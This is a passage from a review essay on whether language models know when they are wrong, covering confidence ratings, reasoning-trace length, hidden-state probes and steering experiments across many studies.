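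Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained probes on all kinds of questions but also tested them on the disagreements alone. Each probe read a model's hidden state at the end of the question, before any answer, and predicted whether a particular model would answer correctly. On the full sets, probes did not consistently predict a model's correctness better from its own states than from another model's. On the disagreements, a model's own states gave better predictions for all three models on all three sets of factual questions.

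The advantage was about 5%, which is easy to misread. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC that a model's own states closed:

share closed = (own AUROC − best other AUROC) / (1 − best other AUROC)

In a version of the analysis that added Qwen3-32B as an observer, Gemma's own states beat the best alternative on TriviaQA by 0.034 AUROC, or 6.8% of the remaining distance to a perfect score. These figures imply AUROCs of about 0.53 and 0.50, so even Gemma's own states were only slightly better than guessing on these questions when averaged over layers. Using the best layer raised the advantage to 0.081.

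The test also puts the observer, B, at a disadvantage. B's states carry information about B's success, which is misleading here because B's result on these questions is always the opposite of A's. Some of the gap may come from this rather than from information about A in A's states. But B's states could mislead more than A's only if they held information about B that A's lacked, which would itself be privileged knowledge. The gap is therefore good evidence that such knowledge exists, though it doesn't reliably show how much a model has.

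In mathematics, a model's own states had no advantage even on problems where the models disagreed. On GSM1K, a set of school-level word problems, other models' states were often better predictors, although each pair of the three smaller models disagreed on only about 140 to 220 problems. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of a mathematical problem lies mostly in its structure, which any model can detect. Whether a model has stored a particular fact depends more on that model. Consistent with this, the advantage of a model's own states on factual questions was near zero in the early layers and grew in later ones, where models seem to retrieve facts.

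Much of the factual signal still came from familiarity with the topic. When the researchers replaced each question with a sentence listing only its names and nouns, the probes kept 54–75% of their above-chance performance on the factual sets. A model may recognise a person's name without having learned the fact needed to answer the question, just as a familiar cue can raise people's feeling of knowing without improving their recall.

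These results are compatible with Moran and Whiting's. A trained probe may find private information in a model's hidden states that the model doesn't use when asked whether it can answer.

### Before and after the answer

Defenders of self-evaluation can reply that most of these tests come too early, because a model can't detect errors in an answer it hasn't seen. Moran and Whiting never showed a model a finished answer to assess, and Ashuach and colleagues' probes used only the question. Seo and colleagues chose the earlier point deliberately, arguing that judging a visible answer is partly a test of reading comprehension. That is a sensible way to isolate self-knowledge, but it removes most of what error detection requires.

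A question is equally hard whichever answer is being judged, so difficulty can't explain why Gemma, when judging finished answers, accepted some wrong answers and rejected other wrong answers to the same question. Difficulty could still explain much of a model's confidence before it answers and some of its confidence afterwards.

Xiao and colleagues' experiments limit this reply, because some of their predictors saw finished answers. For Llama-3.1-8B's answers, the general predictor had an AUROC of 0.781 with the question alone, 0.852 when it also saw the chosen option, and 0.890 with the full response. The predictor was therefore judging more than the question, although some of the last increase may have come from the wording of the response. Yet seeing the response gave models no consistent advantage in judging themselves. In a further test without any training, Qwen3-8B was the best judge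 of all five small models. Its AUROC on Gemma3-4B's answers was 0.82, while Gemma3-4B's AUROC on its own answers was only 0.59.

A model can therefore evaluate an answer without privileged knowledge of it. Knowing the subject seems to help more than having written the answer. This weakens the claim that models have special insight into their own mistakes, but not the claim that they can detect mistakes.

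The predictors in these tests read the response as text in a new prompt, so they may lose information from the original computation. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) studied that loss for two other behaviours: following a user's hint and obeying an instruction hidden in data. They trained monitors on either the model's original internal states or its states when given a version with different wording, formatting or instructions. Monitors using the original states did best, but their AUROC was at most 0.014 higher than that of the best alternative. Their advantage was larger when rewording the input changed what the model did.

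## How well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

A confidence rating can be useful without drawing on any private knowledge if right answers tend to get higher ratings than wrong ones. Early studies had mixed results. Steyvers and Peters cite Kadavath and colleagues (2022) as evidence that models can tell which problems they will solve, and that larger models do this better. According to Zhao and colleagues, Tian and colleagues (2023) got reasonably well-calibrated ratings by asking for them. But Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that ratings were often too high, and that token probabilities usually separated right answers from wrong ones better than ratings did.

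### Small models that are almost always sure

Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, tested seven open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 524 TriviaQA questions. All seven were instruction-tuned, meaning they were text predictors further trained to act as assistants. Each reply gave an answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100. On average, 91.7% of the ratings were 95 or higher, although most models answered only 59% to 76% of the questions correctly. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B never gave a rating below 50.

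The AUROCs ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, and a small number of lower ratings can produce such values. Suppose a model states confidence of 100 for every right answer and 90% of its wrong ones, and 50 for the other 10%, so that it flags one error in ten and raises no false alarms. A random right answer then has a higher rating than a random wrong one 10% of the time and ties with it otherwise, so the AUROC is 0.1 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.55.

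Still, when Cacioli averaged the seven models' ratings for each question, easier questions tended to have higher averages (a correlation of 0.50). This fits the evidence that different models judge difficulty similarly.

Cacioli also tried the ten-class scale that Kumaran and colleagues had used with Gemma 3 27B. With it, five of the seven models answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly. Kumaran and colleagues had shown Gemma an answer to rate, but Cacioli's prompt, as printed, contains an instruction to rate "the answer above" and none to answer the question. The failure may therefore have little to do with the scale.

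Instruction tuning seems to raise confidence ratings. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a Llama model's average rating on a set of school science questions rose from 49.2% to 90.4% after tuning, while its accuracy stayed at 82.2%. The average rating moved closer to the model's accuracy, from 33 points too low to 8 points too high.

Ratings can also bunch together without instruction tuning. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that small models without it often gave ratings of 8 or 10, while the ratings from larger ones varied more. In large instruction-tuned models, confidence based on token probabilities was also often close to its maximum.

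### Thirty-three models on the same questions

Larger and newer models are often better at giving their right answers higher confidence than their wrong ones. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) compared 33 models on up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The models ranged from Gemma 3 1B to some of the most capable available in spring 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Each gave an answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100, with no instruction to reason first. The lowest AUROC was 0.498, for Gemma 3 1B, which is no better than guessing, and the highest was 0.806, for Claude Opus 4.6. More capable models did not always score higher. GPT-5.4 scored 0.649, below the 0.793 of OpenAI's older open model GPT-oss-20B.

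The average AUROC also varied by subject, from 0.750 on applied and professional questions, such as law, medicine and accounting, to 0.662 in natural science and 0.655 in formal reasoning. Models got fewer of the applied questions right than in any other area, so those questions were not easier. Cacioli suggests, but did not test, that a model may have a clearer internal sign of whether it knows a specific fact, whereas in formal reasoning a chain of plausible steps can lead to a wrong answer.

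An overall score can hide such differences. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.71 overall, but 0.89 on applied questions and 0.49 in natural science. But most models' patterns across the six areas are unreliable. When Cacioli split the questions randomly in half, a model's pattern in one half barely predicted its pattern in the other (median correlation 0.16). The best models made so few errors that a handful of questions could change their scores.

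A higher AUROC in a newer model does not always mean better self-checking. Gemma 3 27B scored 0.565 and Gemma 4 31B scored 0.771, but Gemma 4 also correctly answered 83% of the questions that Gemma 3 had got wrong with a confidence of at least 70. On 32 questions that only Gemma 4 got wrong, its average confidence was still 91.

Cacioli interprets the rise in AUROC from 0.708 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.798 for Opus 4.5 as better monitoring. Opus 4.1 had given confident wrong answers to 80 questions. Opus 4.5's average confidence was 7.9 points lower than Opus 4.1's on the ones of these it still got wrong, and 7.8 points lower on the ones it got right. If Opus 4.5 had detected its errors, its confidence should have dropped more on the wrong answers than on the right ones. The nearly equal drops are consistent with Opus 4.5 being better at recognizing which questions are hard.

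The same model can do well on one test and badly on another. Gemma 3 27B's ratings had an AUROC of 0.71 in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment with TriviaQA and the ten-class scale, compared with 0.565 here. Twenty of the 33 models had also taken a separate test in which they chose to keep or withdraw each answer, and their AUROCs on that test did not correlate with their AUROCs on MMLU. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its right answers on the keep-or-withdraw test, but its ratings on MMLU reached an AUROC of 0.769. The two tests used different questions as well as different forms of self-check, so either difference could explain the mismatch.

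The software that reads the ratings can change the result. Cacioli's program recorded a confidence of 50 whenever it could not find a number, which happened in 980 of GPT-oss-120B's 1,500 replies. The first version of the study therefore reported an AUROC of 0.530 for this model and described an unusual failure of monitoring. Excluding the default ratings raised the AUROC to 0.800.

### What moved confidence in a medical test

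*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026), a much smaller study, reports an AUROC of 0.876 for gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. That is higher than the score of any of the 33 models. Nazzal wrote 45 descriptions of fictional patients and asked whether each patient's symptoms pointed to Alzheimer-type decline or to depression. The evidence varied in strength and was clear, conflicting or incomplete. The model received each description with three different prompts and gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating each time.

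Of the 135 trials, 108 had one correct diagnosis, and the model chose it in 93.5% of them. The AUROC therefore depends on seven errors. All seven occurred when the evidence moderately favoured Alzheimer-type decline, five with conflicting information and two with missing information. Because each patient appeared three times, the errors could have come from as few as three patients.

Differences between types of case could account for most of the high AUROC. Based on Nazzal's figures, the AUROC would still have been about 0.86 if every trial had received the average confidence rating for its combination of evidence strength and information quality. Those averages already include the lower ratings of the wrong answers, so this calculation does not fully isolate the effect of case type. In the combination with five errors, the model's average confidence was 76 on the four right answers and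 70 on the five wrong ones, but that is only nine trials.

Nazzal also estimated how much each feature of a case or prompt changed confidence while holding the others fixed:

- Missing information lowered it by 4.8 points.
- Naming the two diagnoses instead of labelling them with letters lowered it by 3.2 points.
- Each additional point of evidence for one diagnosis over the other raised it by 1.1 points.
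- Conflicting information had no significant effect.

Despite the last result, the model's average confidence was about 4.5 points lower in conflicting cases than in clear ones. This difference disappeared once Nazzal accounted for the balance of evidence, presumably because clues for one diagnosis partly cancelled clues for the other. The model seems to have treated conflicting clues as weaker evidence, without lowering its confidence further because they conflicted.

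The effect of naming the diagnoses is harder to justify, since the patients and the evidence were the same. In a separate analysis of the 108 trials, right answers were still rated 5.2 points higher than wrong ones after adjusting for these features. Changing the prompt therefore shifted confidence by more than half the gap between right and wrong answers.

### Trace length and response time

The length of a model's reasoning trace is another sign of its uncertainty. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, using six models built on Qwen2.5 and ten sets of questions. They treated a shorter trace as a sign of higher confidence. The average AUROCs for trace length were within 0.03 of those for the models' stated confidence. In the larger models, adding the two scores gave the best result in 110 of 120 comparisons. Trace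 length therefore provides some information about whether an answer is correct that stated confidence does not.

Difficulty alone does not explain why wrong responses tend to be longer than right ones, though hard problems do need more work. In *ShorterBetter* (2025), two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs answered each problem ten times. Their wrong responses were on average more than 5,000 tokens longer than their right responses to the same problem. This comparison holds difficulty fixed, but the extra length need not come from noticing a mistake, since a model that has gone wrong may just take longer to reach any answer.

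Length is also an imprecise cue. In *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong trace was 1.3 to 4.8 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark, but many right traces were longer than many wrong ones. The relation between length and accuracy varies by model. According to *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 93% for traces of medium length to 44% for the longest tenth. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell less, and Qwen3's hardly changed.

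Devic and colleagues argue that length becomes a useful signal only after training for reasoning. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, disputes this. Qwen3 can answer with or without a reasoning trace, and on open-ended mathematics its output length predicted correctness about equally well in both modes. Both modes use the same trained model, so this comparison alone can't rule out an effect of training, but Althoubi's strongest result came from a model with no reasoning training. Althoubi attributes the disagreement to question format, since Devic and colleagues' pattern did appear on multiple-choice questions.

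Models may also use length, or something related to it, when they rate their confidence. In Cacioli's study of small models, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs tended to give lower ratings after longer traces. The correlation was −0.41, and −0.36 after accounting for question difficulty.

Response time is the closest human counterpart to trace length, and quick answers often make people more confident. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) compared the two measures on visual puzzles. Puzzles that took people longer also tended to produce longer traces, although the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30. Among attempts at the same puzzle, however, people who solved it spent about 27% longer than people who failed, whereas models that failed wrote more than models that succeeded.

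Wang suggests that people give up early when they see little chance of success. The quickest quarter of failed human attempts had a median of 16 edits to the puzzle grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. But each model tried each puzzle only once, so the result may partly reflect weaker models writing more. When Wang analysed people and models separately on a set of relational reasoning problems, longer attempts were more successful for both, but each model made only five to eight errors.

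The meaning of response time and length as cues therefore depends on the task. A slow answer to a factual question may reflect a difficult search of memory, while a long attempt at a puzzle may reflect persistence that leads to the right answer.

### Why ratings can depart from internal signals

A model may have information about its chance of being right and still give a rating that doesn't reflect it. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the components that inflate confidence illustrate one way this could happen. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B wrongly gives Henry Feilden's occupation as "architect". The team replaced such answers with the right one ("politician"), another wording of it ("political leader"), a plausible wrong answer ("priest") or an unrelated phrase ("board game"). The model's preference for high ratings started at about 10, and each type of replacement reduced it by nearly the same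 amount on average, between 7.7 and 8.7.

In these cases, the model seems to have been confident in whichever answer it had chosen, whether or not that answer was true. But when the team analysed cases in which the right answer raised confidence, the ten most important components were all different from the earlier ten. The components that inflate confidence may therefore compete with others that respond to the right answer.

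In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained two probes on the hidden states of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One predicted how often a model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, and the other predicted the confidence it would state. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. If the two directions are at right angles, moving the hidden state along one leaves the other probe's reading unchanged.

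Researchers measure the angle with cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that models contain the information needed for accurate ratings but do not use it when stating their confidence.

Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles, so a cosine similarity near zero between two probes' weights is not very surprising. The probes' scores can still be correlated, because the numbers in a hidden state tend to vary together.

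The timing of the ratings matters more for error detection. Miao and Ungar asked models to rate how likely they were to solve a problem, without solving it. Even when the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the rating came first. The models were therefore predicting success and had no finished answer to check for errors.

Miao and Ungar also found that when the prompt asked for a rating and a solution together, the similarity between the confidence and accuracy directions fell from a high of +0.26 to as low as −0.63. They attribute this to reasoning that interferes with confidence. But they took the hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the wording of the request may have caused the change. The two figures also come from different layers.

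### Calibration without error detection

Miao and Ungar also used their first probe, which estimated the model's chance of success on each question, to correct the ratings. They steered the model's hidden states until its stated confidence was close to the probe's estimate. On mathematics problems, this cut Llama-3.1-8B's calibration error from 14.9 percentage points to 3.7. The corrected ratings were well calibrated, but they could not reflect a mistake in any particular solution because the probe made its estimate before the model began to answer.

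Calibration can improve without any change to the model. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to a sample of answers marked right or wrong, then uses the curve to convert ratings into probabilities. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, it reduced Llama-3.2-3B's calibration error on one set of questions from 0.568 to 0.008. As long as the curve rises, the ratings stay in the same order, so AUROC does not change.

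Confidence ratings can likewise rank right answers above wrong ones even when they are poorly calibrated. In Nazzal's test, gpt-4.1-nano had a calibration error of 0.15 despite its high AUROC, mostly because its stated confidence was too low. GPT-5.5 diagnosed all 108 cases correctly with an average confidence of only 79%, about 21 points too low. Its AUROC was undefined because it had no wrong answers to compare with the right ones.

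A confidence signal with a good AUROC across many questions may still help little in choosing between answers to the same question. Althoubi had eight models answer each problem eight times and compared a simple majority vote with votes weighted by various confidence signals, such as log-probability. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and question set reliably beat the simple majority. The weighted vote chose a different answer in only 1.5% of cases, and in those it was right 56% of the time.

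## Whether hidden states reveal more about errors than the written text

A model's hidden states might show that an answer is wrong even when its wording and stated confidence give no sign of it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, looked for such a signal in reasoning models, which often reach an answer and then recheck it or try another method. They split each reasoning trace wherever a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" suggested a new attempt. They used another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to extract each piece's answer and mark it right or wrong, then trained a probe to predict these marks from the hidden state at the end of each piece.

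The six models had 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and most of the probes had AUROCs above 0.7. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the probe scored 0.84 on MATH, 0.82 on GSM8K (a set of school-level word problems) and 0.67 on logic puzzles. The highest score, above 0.9, was for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME, but that test had only 104 intermediate answers from 25 problems.

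The team also used the probe to decide when the Llama model should stop. On MATH, they ended each trace at the first answer the probe rated more than 85% likely to be right. The model then wrote 24% less text, and its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode whether their answers are right but fail to use this information.

This conclusion combines three claims that need separate evidence:

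- The information is present, meaning that something in the hidden states predicts whether an answer is right.
- The model uses the information, for example to reach a verdict or to decide whether to recheck.
- The information concerns the error itself, not the difficulty of the problem or a style of reasoning that tends to accompany errors.

The NYU results show that the model's hidden states contain information that predicts whether an answer is correct, but not that the model fails to use it. A model that uses this information might still reasonably recheck an answer that has an 85% chance of being right. The probe compared answers across problems, so it may have predicted correctness partly by detecting which problems were hard. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) adds that the models may have seen the MATH problems in training, in which case the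 probe may partly detect memorised answers. Zhang and colleagues also did not compare their probe with a classifier given only the text.

### What a text classifier can miss

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* that a probe on a model's hidden states can never beat the best possible predictor that uses the text, because the model computes those states from the text. If s is the question and the text so far, the hidden states are h = f(s), and any prediction g(h) is also a prediction from the text, g(f(s)). Real text classifiers fall short of that best predictor. When a probe outperforms one, this shows that the probe extracts the information more easily, and a better text classifier may close the gap.

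*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) suggests that hidden states reveal much more about errors than the written text does. Qwen2.5-3B solved MATH problems in numbered steps. A probe on its hidden state after the first step predicted whether the final answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.79, while a classifier that saw only the words of that step scored 0.59. The model's stated confidence averaged 4.87 out of 5 for right solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their errors internally while expressing confidence in the text.

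Yuan and colleagues used a text classifier based on TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives more weight to those that are rare in other texts. It can't follow an argument or check a sum. One of their examples asks how much milk a farmer gets per week from 52 cows that each give 5 litres a day. The model correctly calculates 260 litres a day but then multiplies by 30 instead of 7. It rates its confidence 5 out of 5, while the probe gives the solution an error score of 0.93. Yuan and colleagues say that no surface cue distinguishes this solution from a correct one, but only a classifier that counts words would miss the error, since anyone who knows how many days are in a week can find it by reading the solution.

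The stated confidence was also more informative than the two averages suggest. It separated right solutions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.67.

Subhnil and colleagues found a much smaller gap with a stronger text classifier and far more data. They collected 144,000 reasoning traces on hard mathematics problems from each of two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their probe used hidden states from throughout each trace and scored 0.81 for both models. The text classifier used eleven features, including the frequency of verification and backtracking, the position of the final answer, and sentence length. It scored 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one.

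The team had decided in advance that the probe would count as using information in the hidden states only if it beat the text classifier by at least 0.05, and it did not. The text classifier combined its features through many small decision trees. A simpler classifier that gave each of the same features a fixed weight scored only 0.75 and 0.74, and the probe would have exceeded the 0.05 threshold against it for both models. The probe still provided some extra information, since adding its score to the eleven features raised their AUROC by 0.03 to 0.04.

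Kirin used a probe to predict whether answers to logic questions were correct. The answers came from Ouro-RLTT, a looped model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. The probe read the hidden states for the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and Kirin left out answers that had already stated a conclusion by then. The probe's AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.52 for log-probability. Kirin also compared several text classifiers on the same answers, including two language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeBERTa-v3-large, trained to predict correctness from the text of those 48 tokens.

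| Study | What the classifiers read | Probe | Text classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | First step | 0.79 | Word counts: 0.59 |
| Subhnil and colleagues, larger model | Whole trace | 0.81 | Eleven features, fixed weights: 0.74; decision trees: 0.77 |
| Kirin | First 48 tokens | 0.76 | Qwen: 0.55; word counts: 0.64; DeBERTa: 0.77 |

In Kirin's test, the probe's lead over the text ranged from about 0.2 to slightly below zero, depending on which classifier read the text. The probe tied with DeBERTa, but that result is fragile. The model sometimes stated another conclusion after its first. When Kirin judged each answer by the first conclusion instead of the last, DeBERTa's score fell to 0.52, while the probe's was 0.78. The original test set contained only 45 wrong answers, so a few changed labels could have a large effect.

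### Small samples, early steps and new tasks

The gap that Yuan and colleagues report is also uncertain because the sample is small. The probe's first-step score comes from 89 problems, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.84, so the true gap could be much smaller than 0.20. They list 200 as the sample size for the comparison with the text classifier but report the same probe score, so it is unclear whether the probe and the text classifier were scored on the same solutions.

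Yuan and colleagues also report different AUROCs for complete solutions by the same model: 0.95 to 0.96 in tests with 200 problems and 0.80 with 89. They say the first step already gives 98% of the full solution's performance, but this is true only relative to the lower AUROC. Relative to 0.956, the first step achieves about 63% of the full solution's improvement over chance.

Their highest score, 0.98 for a 72-billion-parameter model, comes from cross-validation on the 100 problems they also used to choose the best layer. This can inflate the result. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same procedure gave 0.92, but the score on 200 new problems was 0.72.

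How well probes predict errors also depends on how far the model has got in its reasoning. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's solutions to GSM8K problems. Hidden states from the first two or three steps gave an average AUROC of 0.61 to 0.63, while those from the end of the reasoning gave 0.83, with a peak of 0.87 at the best layer. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that right and wrong runs of a reasoning model differed mostly near the end. A high AUROC at the end may reflect mistakes already in the text, whereas a probe on the first step often predicts mistakes the model has yet to make.

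Part of the late signal was available without hidden states, since the number of steps alone gave Sun and colleagues an AUROC of 0.65. But their probe was almost as accurate when they compared traces of similar length, so it did not rely mainly on length.

Probes often perform worse on tasks they weren't trained on. The GSM8K probe's score fell from 0.87 to 0.73 on MATH and 0.64 on MMLU. It fell to 0.60 even on GSM8K when the prompt no longer required numbered steps. Yuan and colleagues' probes, trained on mathematics, scored 0.54 to 0.55 on commonsense science questions. These probes seem to have learned much that was specific to a task or its format, though a general signal of error might still exist in a form they didn't detect.

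Differences in task may also explain conflicting results about whether training for long reasoning matters. Zhang and colleagues' probe did much worse on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which lacks this training, than on a version that has it, and they suggest that the training strengthens the signal. Yet Sun and colleagues got their 0.87 from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct too, using easier problems and a different combination of hidden states.

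### Right and wrong answers to the same question

Kirin's looped-model study also tested how much of the signal reflected question difficulty. The 0.05 AUROC gain mentioned earlier, over a baseline with facts about the question, came from a second set of 1,164 harder logic questions. Its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.01 to 0.11, so the data are compatible with no improvement.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports a similar result. Hidden states improved predictions of correctness over features of the prompt by at most about 3 percentage points, which was within the noise. The paper argues that hidden states must encode whether the model is about to refuse a question, because the model itself determines whether it refuses. Correctness also depends on the world, so the hidden states need not encode it.

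Difficulty can't fully explain Kirin's results, though. In 73 pairs of answers to the same question, one right and one wrong, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time. The baseline, which combined log-probabilities with facts about the question, did so only 52% of the time.

But the signal was also in the text, since a TF-IDF classifier picked the right answer in 75% of these pairs. The probe may also not have been detecting errors. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer usually reached its conclusion sooner, and the probe picked the right answer in 76% of the pairs where this happened but only 52% of the others. It may therefore have detected early signs that the model was about to rush to a conclusion. Those signs help predict a wrong answer, but a probe can detect them without finding a mistake, and the model may not yet have made one.

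The result did not clearly extend beyond this model and task. The probe picked the right answer in 53% of 253 pairs on GSM8K, and in 57% of 102 pairs with another version of Ouro on the logic questions, neither reliably above chance.

Yuan and colleagues made a similar comparison with five solutions per problem, but only 13 to 24 problems per model had both right and wrong solutions. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's average error score was 0.48 for wrong solutions and 0.28 for right ones. For the 14-billion-parameter version, the scores were closer, at 0.50 and 0.45. For a reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, right solutions had higher error scores than wrong ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

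### Mistakes that a correctness probe misses

A probe with a good overall AUROC can still miss most errors of a particular kind. Subhnil and colleagues were especially interested in traces ruined by a single step. For example, a model might choose a valid method, make a sign error, and then continue from the wrong result. To find such steps, they restarted the model from many points in each wrong trace, usually eight times per point. They counted a step as ruining the solution if the model still had a reasonable chance of success from some earlier point but almost every continuation from that step onwards failed.

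The 8-billion-parameter model's probe missed 81% of these traces, meaning it gave them at least a 50% chance of being right. It also missed 80% of traces on problems the model had almost no chance of solving from the start, but only 47% of traces that the model could still have rescued at every point tested.

These rates depend heavily on the 50% cutoff. Only about 17% of the model's traces were wrong, so the prior odds that a trace was right were almost 5 to 1. A well-calibrated probe's estimate that a trace is right can fall below 50% only if its input is about five times as likely in a wrong trace as in a right one.

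The cutoff doesn't explain why ruined traces got higher scores than rescuable ones. The difference remained after Subhnil and colleagues accounted for trace length, problem difficulty, the position of the answer and the model's initial chance of success. One possible reason is that a trace shows few signs of trouble when the model carries a mistake forward consistently, as in the worked sums that repeated the same wrong total.

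The hidden states contain information that separates these two kinds of failure, although the first probe did not detect it. The team trained a second probe partly on how often the restarted attempts succeeded, and it tended to rank the two kinds in the opposite order. The first probe gave a ruined trace the higher score in 76% of random pairs, compared with 40% for the second. The probes also differed in several other ways, so the change in training data may not be the only cause of the reversal.

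Locating the step that ruins a trace was harder. This step tends to come late, typically 70% to 75% of the way through, so a simple rule is to guess the same fraction of every trace's length. For the smaller model, this rule came within two steps of the right place in 46.9% of traces. A probe trained specifically to find the step came that close in 46.3%, and none of its ten training runs beat the rule. Averaging five of these probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points, but only under one of two training settings. For the larger model, the one probe tested scored 42.9%, compared with 50.3% for the rule.

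The probes may have been trained on poor data. Subhnil and colleagues found that their software had read many hidden states too early in the text, and for about half of the traces, the state recorded for the final step came from an earlier step. The labels were also noisy because each depended on at most 16 restarted attempts. A better probe might still find the step where the reasoning went wrong, but these results give no good evidence that the correctness signal locates it.

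### Trying to improve reasoning with the signal

If hidden states show that a solution is going wrong, changing them might put it right. Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using their probe on Qwen2.5-3B and its 7-billion-parameter counterpart:

- Steering the hidden states away from the probe's error direction raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. The strongest setting lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 6 points.
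- Choosing the solution with the lowest error score out of 12 gave the smaller model 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote.
- Asking the models to revise every answer lowered accuracy by 3 points. Asking only when the answer was actually wrong raised it by 1 point.
- Patching hidden states from a right solution into a new attempt lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to 35%. An equal blend of the two states lowered it to zero.

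The experiments don't establish Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that the signal is diagnostic but not causal. Choosing among finished solutions and asking for revisions don't change the signal, so they can't test what it causes. Patching changed everything else in the hidden state too, and the model could no longer write coherent text, so the result shows little about the effect of the signal itself. Steering was more selective, but the probe may have learned a pattern that accompanies errors without the model using it.

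Nwadike and colleagues addressed this last problem by testing several kinds of direction. They trained a very small model, with 3 million parameters, on a version of Countdown in which the model writes "BACK" when it abandons an attempt. For example, if the model must make 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, starting with 6 × 75 = 450 leads to a dead end, but starting with 10 × 50 = 500 works because 500 − 75 = 425. By the end of a trace, probes predicted whether the final answer was right with an AUROC of about 0.94.

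The team then steered the model using the probes' directions, the average difference between right and wrong traces, and directions optimised to make a right answer more likely. None consistently helped. In the tests on the model's attention heads, the best settings corrected 5 of 256 answers and spoiled 3 or 4 others. The failure of the optimised directions is informative because the team chose them for their effect on the answer, but the team tested only fixed additions to the hidden states of one tiny model. The steering also changed how often the model backtracked, so the directions did affect its behaviour without improving its reasoning.

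Kirin also tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction for the looped model, with no more success. The probe was more useful for deciding which finished answers to trust. When Kirin kept the 70% of answers with the highest scores, 92.6% were right, compared with 88.4% when the scores used only surface features. That probe read the reasoning up to the final answer. A probe that read only the first 48 tokens added nothing measurable once Kirin had the details of four finished answers to each question, including how much they agreed.

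Other interventions have improved reasoning. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) used a different steering direction for each phase of a solution. This raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 79.3% to 84.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 47.3% on MATH. Sun and colleagues steered the same model only when its hidden states strayed too far from the average path of correct solutions. Accuracy rose by about 7.6 percentage points on problems that took six or seven steps but hardly changed on shorter ones.

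These gains show that changing hidden states can improve reasoning, so the failures elsewhere don't reveal a general limit. But the gains are weak evidence of error detection, because pushing hidden states towards the typical path of a correct solution could help even if they contain no signal of a mistake.

A signal can also detect errors that the model can't fix. Sun and colleagues found that inserting "Wait, let me double check" before every final answer lowered accuracy by 30.5 percentage points. Inserting it only when their probe predicted an error reduced the loss to 0.7 points. Selectively prompting for another reasoning step instead raised accuracy by 0.9 points. In that step, the model corrected 26 of the 90 wrong solutions that the probe had flagged but made 14 correct ones wrong.

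Final accuracy is therefore a poor test of whether a model uses information about its errors. Kumaran and colleagues tested this more directly. In their experiments on the signal that Gemma stores after an answer, they measured changes in the model's verdicts and stated confidence.

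## Whether written rechecks catch wrong answers

A model that gives a one-word verdict has to judge the answer without writing out any work, but a model that writes "wait, let me check" can redo the calculation in text and compare the two results. Written rechecks should therefore be good at catching errors. When a recheck fails to catch one, it may have had no effect on the answer, or it may have missed the error, for example by repeating the same mistake. The final answer is wrong in both cases, so it isn't enough to tell which happened.

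### What makes a model write "wait"

If rechecks respond to errors, an error should change the model's internal state in a way that makes "wait" more likely. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) examined a reasoning model's hidden states just before it wrote "wait". They found a small set of features, or patterns in those states, that raise or lower the word's probability. Different features led to different behaviour, such as starting again, recalling facts, expressing uncertainty or double-checking. A suspected error is therefore only one possible reason for writing "wait".

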